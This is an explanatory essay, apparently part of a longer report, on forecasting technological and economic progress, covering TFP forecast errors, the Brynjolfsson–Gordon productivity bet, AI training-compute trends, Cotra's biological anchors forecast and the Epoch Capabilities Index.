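Experts seem to do better when researchers don't ask them to predict costs directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which specialists rate how complex a design is and how much it has to be customised. Researchers then use the record of similar technologies to convert the ratings into a likely cost fall per doubling. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83% to 100%. The method could help with new technologies, which have no cost trend to extend.

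### What the samples leave out

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant. The 13 include crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 14% a year. Removing them is reasonable in a study of improving technologies, but Farmer and Lafond used the full record to decide which ones were improving. A forecaster partway through that record would not have known which trends would last. The error formula therefore describes technologies that kept improving, and it probably understates the risk of error for a technology that has improved until now but may not continue to.

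The sample is also dominated by chemicals and metals, which make up 39 of the 53 technologies. Much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so forecasts for those products were never tested against the oil shocks of the 1970s, which sharply raised the price of the chemical industry's raw materials. Farmer and Lafond removed a random half of the technologies 10,000 times, and the growth of the errors stayed the same. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a small group of products, but the random halves would also have been mostly chemicals and metals.

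The data leave out products that failed early, because Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten years of cost and production figures. Magnetic bubble memory, which several chip makers launched in the late 1970s and gave up in the 1980s, would probably not have qualified. Forecasters of a new technology's cost also face the risk that it will disappear, which none of these hindcasts includes.

Forecasters also have to decide what to count as one technology. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that, for electrolysers, pooling all designs and regions can produce quite different cost projections than treating them separately, even with the same learning rate.

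All these tests use the cost of one unit of a fairly well-defined good. The unit can still change over time, as it did for television sets, which improved greatly while the records counted each one as a single set. Farmer and Lafond argue that better units would make the forecasts more accurate, which is plausible. But a tonne of ammonia or a watt of capacity is about as stable a unit as a forecaster will find, and halving the cost means the same thing at any price level. The error rates from these tests may therefore not apply to an index without these properties, such as a composite score.

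## Total factor productivity

Economists measure the technology of a whole economy by its total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that capital and labour don't account for. Governments have relied on productivity forecasts in their budgets for decades, so there is a long public record of how accurate those forecasts have been.

### Solow's residual

Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, set out the calculation in 1957. He wrote output Y as a product of technology A, capital K and labour L:

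Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

The constant α lies between 0 and 1. *Notes for Solow (1957)*, a set of lecture notes, lists the two assumptions behind the method. Each input earns what its last unit adds to output, and doubling both inputs doubles output. Under these assumptions α equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, which appears in national accounts. Turning the equation into growth rates gives

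g_A = g_Y − α · g_K − (1 − α) · g_L

where each g is a yearly growth rate and g_A is the growth of TFP, also called the Solow residual.

Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours of work by 1%, and capital's share is 0.35. Capital accounts for 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 percentage points of the growth, and labour for 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 points. The remaining 0.95 points are TFP growth.

In this example, output per hour, or labour productivity, grows by 2%. TFP growth accounts for 0.95 points of that, and the other 1.05 points come from each worker having more capital to work with. A country that buys more machines of a familiar kind raises its output per hour but not its TFP. Most forecasts and news reports use output per hour because it requires no estimate of the capital stock.

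Solow applied the method to the United States from 1909 to 1949, when output per hour about doubled. He attributed seven-eighths of the increase to the residual and the rest to extra capital.

### Why Abramovitz called it a measure of ignorance

*Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870* (Abramovitz, 1956) had reached a similar result a year earlier. US output per person quadrupled between the 1870s and the decade ending in 1953, while combined labour and capital per person rose by only 14%, so the productivity of those resources must have risen by about 250%. Abramovitz called this figure "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth, because economists knew little about why productivity rises.

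His own figures show how much the residual depends on technical choices. When he weighted labour and capital by their earnings in the 1870s instead of the 1920s, the growth in inputs rose to 44% and the growth in productivity fell to 175%. He also thought that the standard measures undercounted both inputs, and whatever they miss ends up in the residual. Fewer teenagers and old men were working, so the average hour of labour was more productive, and the capital figures left out spending on research, education and health.

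Measured TFP also reflects the business cycle. In a recession firms keep some workers and machines with little to do, so output falls faster than the inputs. If output falls by 2%, hours fall by 1% and capital grows by 1%, the formula gives a fall in TFP of 1.7%, even if technology has not changed. Hall (1989), in *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual*, tested whether the residual responds to shifts in demand, which a pure measure of technology should not do, and found that it did in a great many industries. He attributed this mainly to market power and increasing returns, both of which violate Solow's assumptions.

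Small measurement errors also matter, because the residual is small. If statisticians understate capital growth by one percentage point in the example above, they overstate TFP growth by 0.35 points, more than a third of the total. Feder (2025) adds that standard TFP misses part of what innovation does, because some inventions change how firms combine labour and capital as well as how much they produce with them.

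Spending on intangible assets, such as software, training and new ways of organising work, makes measured TFP too low at first and too high later. While a firm is building these assets, statisticians record the hours its staff spend on the work but little extra output. Later the assets help to produce goods, but statisticians don't count them as capital.

### The turns that forecasters missed

Abramovitz noted that output per hour had risen at a fairly constant rate since the 1880s and wondered whether this would continue. It did for about twenty years. The table shows how a forecaster would have fared by assuming, at the start of each later period, that US nonfarm output per hour would keep growing at the previous period's average rate. The rates are rounded.

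| Period | Growth expected | Actual growth | Error in the level at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1995 | 2.8% | 1.5% | 32% too high |
| 1995–2005 | 1.5% | 2.8% | 12% too low |
| 2005–2019 | 2.8% | 1.4% | 21% too high |
| 2019–2026 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 6% too low |

These errors are small next to those in technology forecasts. A forecast of solar module prices that was off by 21% after 14 years would be excellent. But productivity grows so slowly that the same errors mean the forecast growth rate was wrong by a factor of nearly two each time.

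In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) used each decade's average growth in US productivity to predict the next decade's. Past growth explained less than 1% of the variation in later growth for output per hour and about 2% for TFP. The long-run average of around 2% a year was a better guide than the latest decade's growth. For unit costs, by contrast, the latest figure is the right place to start.

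The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for the US Congress, regularly reviews its forecasting record since 1976. Its reviews list shifts in the productivity trend among the main causes of its large errors, along with recessions and swings in oil prices. In the 1970s the CBO, like most forecasters, expected productivity growth to return to its earlier pace, and its forecasts were too high. When productivity growth picked up in the 1990s, its forecasts were too low. In January 1997 it expected the economy to grow by a little over 2% a year, but growth exceeded 4% in each of the next four years. Private forecasters and the White House made much the same mistakes, which suggests the CBO wasn't unusually careless.

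Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, recognized the 1990s productivity pickup early. He argued in 1996 that the official productivity figures had to be too low, since company profits were rising while prices were not. Later revisions largely supported him. Forecasters who only extrapolate the official figures cannot catch such errors in them.

After the slowdown of the mid-2000s, forecasters became pessimistic. According to Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, the CBO cut its ten-year forecast of growth in output per hour from 1.8% a year in 2016 to 1.5% in 2017. Output per hour outside farming has since grown about 2% a year, so the cut probably moved the forecast the wrong way. Fernald (2016), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, used trends in productivity and population to forecast GDP growth of 1½% to 1¾% a year for roughly the next decade. GDP actually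 grew about 2.5% a year from 2016 to 2024. In a 2015 Cato Institute volume, Dale Jorgenson and two colleagues projected that potential GDP (what the economy can produce at normal employment) would grow 1.56% to 2.20% a year over 2012–22. Actual GDP grew about 2.4% a year, though some of that was recovery from the high unemployment of 2012.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) repeatedly overestimated productivity growth. When the government set it up in 2010, output per hour had stalled after the financial crisis, and the OBR expected growth to return to about 2% a year, close to the average before the crisis. The recovery didn't come, and each new forecast delayed it a little further. Output per hour grew by about 0.2% a year in the five years to 2017. A forecast of 2% a year over such a period overstates the final level by 9%, which makes a large difference to forecast tax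 revenue.

The OBR had blamed slow productivity growth on temporary problems such as weak investment, which was a reasonable guess in 2010 but became less so each year. In November 2017 it cut its forecast of productivity growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year, and in November 2025 it cut its medium-term forecast again, by 0.3 points to 1%. Repeating the latest five-year average would have been much more accurate for most of that period, although the same rule would have missed every turning point in the American table.

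### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

All these forecasts assume that productivity grows by some percentage each year and argue about the percentage. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, questioned the assumption. He proposed that TFP rises by about the same amount each year, so its percentage growth slowly declines:

exponential model: A(t+1) = A(t) · (1 + g)

additive model: A(t+1) = A(t) + b

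If US TFP is set to 1 in 1947 and rises by a constant amount each year, that amount is about 0.025. This is 2.5% growth at first, but 1.25% after 40 years, when TFP has doubled, and 1% after 60 years. On this view the slowdown needs no special explanation, because forecasters expected a constant percentage growth rate that the data gave them no reason to expect.

Philippon estimated both models on data from 1947 to 1983 and used them to forecast 1984 to 2019. The table gives rounded values for both models, with the exponential passing through the same points in 1947 and 1983.

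| Year | Additive | Exponential | Growth rate, additive | Growth rate, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 1983 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 2019 | 2.80 | 3.61 | 0.9% | 1.8% |

By 2019 the exponential forecast was 29% above the additive one, and actual TFP had stayed much closer to the additive forecast. Philippon repeated the comparison on data for 23 countries going back to 1890, letting both trends change over time. For the United States, the additive model's errors ten years ahead were 25% to 45% smaller than the exponential model's.

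Jenner and Wheeler (2023), in *Trends in productivity*, a paper from the treasury of New South Wales, Australia, also report that the additive model forecasts more accurately out of sample and predicts declining TFP growth. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, gave the additive model a low prior probability in a statistical test, and the US data still favoured it. They also found that professional forecasts fit the additive model, which suggests that forecasters had been lowering their expectations without a theory that implied they should.

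Philippon's additive model warrants caution. He estimates that the current US trend began around 1930, and to fit the more distant past he needs several straight segments with different slopes. A series of straight segments, each steeper than the last, can look much like an exponential over a long period. A forecaster who trusted the additive model in 1925 would have been too low for decades, and the model does not predict when the next break will come. A technology as broad as AI might cause one.

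Whether TFP growth looks linear also depends on how the production function is written. Solow's A multiplies the combined contribution of capital and labour, while many growth models have technology multiply labour alone. The two versions are equivalent if the labour version equals A raised to the power 1/(1 − α), where α is the capital share. With a capital share of 0.35, a TFP series of 1, 2, 3 becomes an accelerating series of roughly 1, 2.9, 5.4. The claim that technology grows by constant amounts therefore partly reflects the choice of Solow's index. A linear forecast of that index can still be good, and Philippon notes that once capital accumulates, output per hour curves upward even though TFP grows linearly. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* describes TFP as basically a technology multiplier, and any multiplier can be rescaled in this way.

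Most of the evidence comes from countries that grew quickly after the Second World War and then slowed down together, so a sample of 23 such countries provides far fewer than 23 independent tests.

### A bet on the 2020s

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford have a bet on US productivity growth this decade. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here* (McAfee, 2026), Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in US private non-farm business grows by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The stake is $400, but Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that it was more of a reputational bet (*Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, 2025).

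Brynjolfsson argued that AI was a general-purpose technology, one that affects almost every industry, and that its benefits were still to come. Gordon replied that productivity growth had averaged only 1.1% a year in the 2010s and would have to rise by more than 60% for Brynjolfsson to be right. He has long argued that electricity, the combustion engine and indoor plumbing were one-time gains that computers could not match. Gordon (2018) calculated that US economic growth had fallen from 3.2% a year in 1970–2006 to 1.4% in 2006–2016, despite continuing innovation.

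Brynjolfsson is well ahead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, reports that output per hour grew 2.3% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. He wins if it grows by more than about 0.8% a year from then until the end of 2029, which is slower than it grew even in the 2010s.

The quarterly figures are too erratic to be very informative. In November, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported the bureau's first estimate, an annual rate of 3.6%. A month later, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) reported that the bureau had raised it to 4.9%, while economists polled by Reuters had expected 4.5%. The estimate of growth over the whole year changed less, from 2.1% to 2.4%.

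The longer average also changes with revisions. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth since the end of 2019 at 2.0% a year. Another year at 2.4% could lift that only to about 2.1%, so most of the rise to 2.3% came from revisions to earlier years. Further revisions could reduce Brynjolfsson's lead, but only large ones would erase it.

Winning the bet would not establish what caused the growth. Output per hour also rises when firms install more equipment, and they are building many data centres. McAfee, Brynjolfsson's co-author and business partner, reports their colleague Daniel Rock's view that any AI effect visible in the figures so far comes from the machine learning of the 2010s, because generative AI is too new to show up. The 2.3% growth rate is also only slightly above the average since 1947, which the bureau gives as 2.2%. Someone who had bet in 2020 on a return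 to the long-run average, with no opinion about AI, would also be winning.

### Does TFP show a new technology too late?

AI improved quickly on its own benchmarks in the years when US productivity growth halved. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson point out that the error rate in labelling photographs on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from over 30% in 2010 to 2.2% in 2017. Solow similarly said in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) calculate that if productivity growth had not slowed after 2005, US output at the end of 2019 would have been about $4.2 trillion, or roughly a fifth, higher.

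Brynjolfsson and his co-authors explain the gap with the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips before it rises. For example, suppose a company's 100 employees make 100 units a year, and it moves five of them off production to redesign the work around new software. Output falls to 95 while hours stay the same, so output per hour drops by 5%. When the redesign is finished, all 100 employees return and make 110 units. Measured productivity jumps by 16%, but the company has really made an investment that raised its output by 10%. When a large part of the economy does this at once, measured national productivity dips too.

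Productivity gains have sometimes come long after the technology behind them. Half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919, some thirty years after the technology became practical, and manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, once owners had rebuilt their plants around electric motors. Computers spread through offices in the 1980s, but productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that correcting for computer-related intangible investment would make the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 about 16% higher than the official figure. Early in 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote that the US was moving from investment into a "harvest phase".

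The argument is of limited use for forecasting because productivity figures would also be weak if the technology had no value. Unless someone states in advance how long the dip will last, no figure can count against the theory. Brynjolfsson's bet helps because it has a set date.

The J-curve can explain part of the slowdown, but hardly most of it. Uncounted investment lowers measured growth only while its share of the economy is rising. To explain the whole slowdown from 2.8% to 1.4% a year between 2005 and 2019, that share would have had to rise by about a sixth of all output in 14 years, and AI spending in those years was far smaller than that. Several economists on a panel run by the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago similarly thought that measurement error in general played a part. Richard Schmalensee, also on the panel, saw no sign that it was the most important factor in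 such a widespread slowdown.

Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, doubts that gains from AI have begun to show up in productivity. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, but a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder rose only 0.2% over the year. He expects AI to raise productivity less than computers did because it creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools mostly avoided. Later figures are stronger, but the headline numbers from late 2026 do not include the adjustment he called for.

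A forecaster can believe in rapid AI progress without forecasting rapid economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion of AI capabilities is already under way. They still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a baseline, because they expect AI to affect GDP with "long and variable lags".

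TFP forecasts based on AI's effects on particular tasks, instead of on past TFP, are still uncertain. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers that both multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. Daron Acemoglu put the share at about 4.6% and the saving at about 14%, for a TFP gain of roughly 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel chose different inputs and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year. The forecasts differ by a factor of about ten, ranging from a gain too small to notice in the national accounts to one comparable to the computer boom.

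## Training compute as a predictor of AI progress

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a measure that AI researchers can count, unlike TFP, which is calculated as a remainder. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, over many examples until its outputs improve.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimates training compute by counting operations. AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the deep learning boom in 2012, went through 1.2 million pictures 90 times during training. Each picture took 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, which count as two operations each, and training triples the total because it also runs backwards through the network. That makes about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. As a check, OpenAI multiplied the speed of AlexNet's two graphics cards by their running time, assumed they worked at a third of peak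 speed, and got nearly the same figure. When a paper gave too little detail to count operations, OpenAI used only the second method. It aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true figure.

OpenAI chose compute partly because it is easy to measure. Better algorithms and data also improve AI but are hard to track. A stronger argument for compute came two years later.

### Scaling laws

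A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. Its prediction error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of training compute C:

L(C) = a · C^(−b)

A language model's loss can be modeled as L = aC^(−b), where C is training compute, a is a constant and b is about 0.05. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A loss of 2.0 becomes 1.78, so the typical probability the model gives the right word rises from 13.5% to 16.8%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

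This is Wright's law with compute in place of cumulative production, and it gave forecasters a measured relation between compute and a model's performance. It holds only if the model and its training text grow in proportion. DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that the 2020 work had the proportions wrong, and that for a given amount of compute developers should train smaller models on more text. Later versions also include a minimum error, because no model can predict text perfectly.

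The scaling law does not predict which abilities will appear, or when. The loss is an average over every word, so a fall from 2.0 to 1.78 could come from better grammar, better recall of place names or better arithmetic. A forecaster who knows exactly how much compute a developer will use in 2030 can estimate the loss, but still needs another premise to conclude that the model can do a given job.

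### The trend of 2018

OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. From 1959 to 2012, compute had doubled about every two years, a pace that would have produced only a sevenfold increase since 2012. OpenAI wrote that the trend could last "several more years", without giving a date.

The "AI and Compute" trend stopped almost at once. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), a forum post, counted less than one doubling in the compute used for the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. Continuing the trend would have required a run about 100 times as large as the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, so the forecast was too high by a factor of about 100 after three years. A forecast of no change would have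 been off by less than a factor of two.

The post's count depends on some guesswork. It estimated that training AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, took 2 × 10²³ operations. With an earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁴, the trend would have roughly continued. The two estimates differ because they were based on different interpretations of DeepMind's description of the training.

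The early rate could not last because budgets were growing much faster than hardware was improving. Compute is money spent multiplied by operations per dollar. OpenAI put the growth in compute at roughly tenfold a year, and machine learning chips delivered about 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, so spending had to rise about sevenfold a year. That was easy at first, since AlexNet ran on two graphics cards, but by 2018 the hardware for the largest runs cost several million dollars. At sevenfold growth, $5 million becomes $1 trillion, OpenAI's figure for the world's annual hardware budget, in a little over six years. OpenAI had compared the cost of the largest runs with that budget and concluded that absolute limits were far away.

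### Growth since 2020

Epoch AI later judged OpenAI's estimate too aggressive. With more models in the sample, the doubling time for 2012 to 2022 is 5.7 months. The table gives more recent rates, mostly from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
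| New AI computing capacity sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Length of a training run, since 2020 | 1.4× | 2.1 years |

Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2 times a year, close to the growth in compute. Spending still accounts for about three-quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cost around $500 million. If cost keeps growing 3.5 times a year, the largest run in 2030 would cost about $260 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. Epoch AI expects the trends to continue until about then.

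Training runs have also grown twice as fast per year as new capacity, which is possible only while each run uses a larger share of the chips or lasts longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that the largest runs will reach that length around 2027. If runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would drop from 5× to about 3.6× a year unless developers add chips faster.

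Computing capacity is still growing quickly. The amount sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and has since grown about 2.5-fold a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Total installed capacity would keep rising even if sales levelled off. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found the same growth rate, a doubling every nine months, in the performance of the fastest machines, as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both rose 1.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tripled its capacity, measured in electrical power, in both 2024 and 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 implies growth of roughly 2.5-fold a year.

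### Biological anchors

The best-known use of training compute to forecast an outcome is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at Open Philanthropy. It estimates in what year a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), which Cotra defined as a model that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

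She first estimated how many operations the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so she based this estimate on six guesses about how much computation produced it or would match it. Epoch AI lists her central estimates and the weight she gave each.

| Anchor | Assumption | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
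| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized, feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

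Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were far too low. She was most uncertain about the horizon, which is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

Cotra's second step was to project how much effective compute a developer could afford. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so a run that gets the same result with half the operations has the same effective compute. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the operations needed every two to three years, and that after 2025 spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

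Combining the two steps gave probabilities of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The model's median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

### Why the date moved

In 2022 Cotra brought her median forecast forward to 2040. She did so because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, a lower bar than automating science in general, and because she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computing power a dollar bought in 2020.

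The forecast's larger error was about algorithmic progress. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using John Crox's comparison of it with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of compute, but she had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the estimate for 2020 to 2025 was 3 times. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to the middle anchors, takes about 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the higher one. When Crox put the new numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

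Alexander takes this as evidence that the method was sound and one input was wrong. He has a good case for the growth rates, which anyone can now check. Nobody can yet check the anchors, because no transformative model exists to show how much compute such a model needs. He notes that 2030 matches current opinion, but current opinion is also a forecast, and compute models helped to form it.

The lifetime anchor, the lowest of Cotra's anchors, has arguably been tested. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year for five years, that is equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations in 2020 terms. This is ten times the lifetime anchor, yet nothing like an industrial revolution had followed by 2025. At Cotra's own rate of algorithmic progress, the same run is equivalent to only 2 × 10²⁷ operations, which is below the anchor. Whether training runs have passed even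 the lowest anchor therefore depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress.

Critics had found some of the weak points early. According to Alexander, the blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the complicated model rested on one or two guessed inputs, mainly Moore's law. He also pointed out that Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress largely on one paper about image classifiers. She had acknowledged this, writing that she had done "very little research" on it. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluator Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used a single fixed value for each key growth rate. The model gave less than a 10% probability to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

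Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the approach. He expected a new kind of AI that no multiplier on compute could represent, and argued that if existing methods would take until 2050, researchers would find it well before then. In Alexander's view, no such new kind of AI has appeared, but Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late a forecast.

Cotra's recent forecasts start from what models can do. In January 2026 she predicted ten milestones for the year in areas such as mathematics, video and game play. In August she scored them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), and found that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. The results were mixed, with AI far ahead of her forecast in mathematics but nowhere near able to plan a wedding. Earlier in the year, Planned Obsolescence had put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end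 of 2026 at about 10%.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that compute models as a group now give central dates in the 2030s for artificial general intelligence. Their RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was drafted mostly by language models. They also warn that too few forecasts have resolved to calibrate any of the field's methods.

### Measuring better algorithms

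Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance and measuring how much compute successive methods need to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, whose paper Cotra relied on, retrained image classifiers until each matched AlexNet. The best method of 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because researchers can tune their methods to a narrow test, and she doubted that gains there would carry over in full to a transformative model.

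Her adjustment was reasonable but in the wrong direction. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites later research in which the measured speed of algorithmic progress differs tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, so most of the possible reductions in compute had already happened, while methods for the hardest tasks could still improve a lot.

For language models, researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Extrapolated over five years, that interval ranges from a 20-fold to a 4,000-fold reduction in the compute needed.

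The definition of effective compute is also partly circular. Suppose a new method needs 10²⁵ operations to match a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ with the old one. The algorithmic gain is then 3, and the new model's effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵, the number of operations the old method would have needed to do equally well. Effective compute is therefore partly a measure of capability, expressed in operations. If a model turns out better than its training compute suggested, the analyst credits the algorithms, and the relation between effective compute and capability holds again. Economists attribute unexplained growth to TFP in much the same way.

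Effective compute can still be useful for forecasting. A researcher could estimate the algorithmic gain from one period, or one set of tests, and use it to predict performance in another. Unlike a fit to the same results that produced the estimate, such a prediction can turn out to be wrong. Comparisons over long periods are harder to test. Nobody has trained a model with 2020 methods on 10²⁹ operations, so any comparison at that scale relies on extending the old scaling law far beyond the data.

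### Compute that the index leaves out

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was better at coding than its predecessor GPT-4.5 although it had probably used less training compute. A forecaster who ranked the two by compute would have put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in training methods. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, had taken about 100 times as much compute as post-training, which refines the model afterwards. In 2024 researchers found much more effective ways to do post-training with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led the model to correct answers. Tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing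 performance.

Training compute as a measure of AI progress depends on which models are counted. The compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, which comes to a factor of more than 50 over the two and a half years after GPT-4's release in March 2023. Most of the best models of that period, such as OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Yet progress on benchmarks sped up. Epoch AI's combined benchmark score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

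Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing as much as tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to matching it in eight months. After that, developers have to enlarge the whole run to keep scaling. The size of their data centres may also limit them. OpenAI had used about 100 times as much compute for each full GPT generation as for the one before, and a GPT-5 that followed this pattern would have needed more than 10²⁷ operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that only one data centre, xAI's Colossus, was thought to be large enough for a run of that size, and that other companies would have to spread the work across several sites, which is less efficient.

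Training compute has also become harder to count than it was for AlexNet, because some models are now trained on data generated by larger models. It is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

The index covers only the final training run, so it leaves out most of the compute that developers use. Epoch AI found that the largest share of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Those experiments also produce better algorithms, so a slowdown in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too. A forecast that projects the two separately would miss this connection.

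Running models takes a growing share of AI compute. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Models that reason at length before answering perform better with more compute for that reasoning, so the same trained model can score differently depending on how much its user spends. Operations per second is a poor measure of the capacity to run models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because running agents also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data.

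## Composite indices of AI capability

A composite AI capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, so it measures the model's performance rather than an input such as training compute. The best-documented example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI scales so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

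### Why single benchmarks wear out

A benchmark separates AI models well only while they score in the middle of its range, because weak models of differing ability all score near 0% and strong ones all score near 100%. Epoch AI points out that models now improve so quickly that they spend little time in between.

Scores on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of working out whom or what a pronoun refers to, are now close to the maximum. On the curve that Ho and colleagues fitted, OpenAI's o1 should score about 91% and its successor o3 about 92%, although o3 was well ahead on harder tests. A forecaster can't extend a line through such scores for long, because it soon passes 100%. A harder test leaves room to measure further progress, but its scores form a new series with no connection to the old one.

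### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

Examiners have a similar problem when students sit different papers, and they solve it with a set of methods called item response theory. The ECI applies the same idea to AI models. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, the capability at which a model scores 50%, and a slope α, which sets how sharply scores rise around that point. The expected score is

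score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the same logistic curve, with capability in place of time. For example, if a model has a capability of 1.5 and a benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 2, then α(C − D) is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 ECI points. WeirdML consists of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI of abstract visual puzzles.

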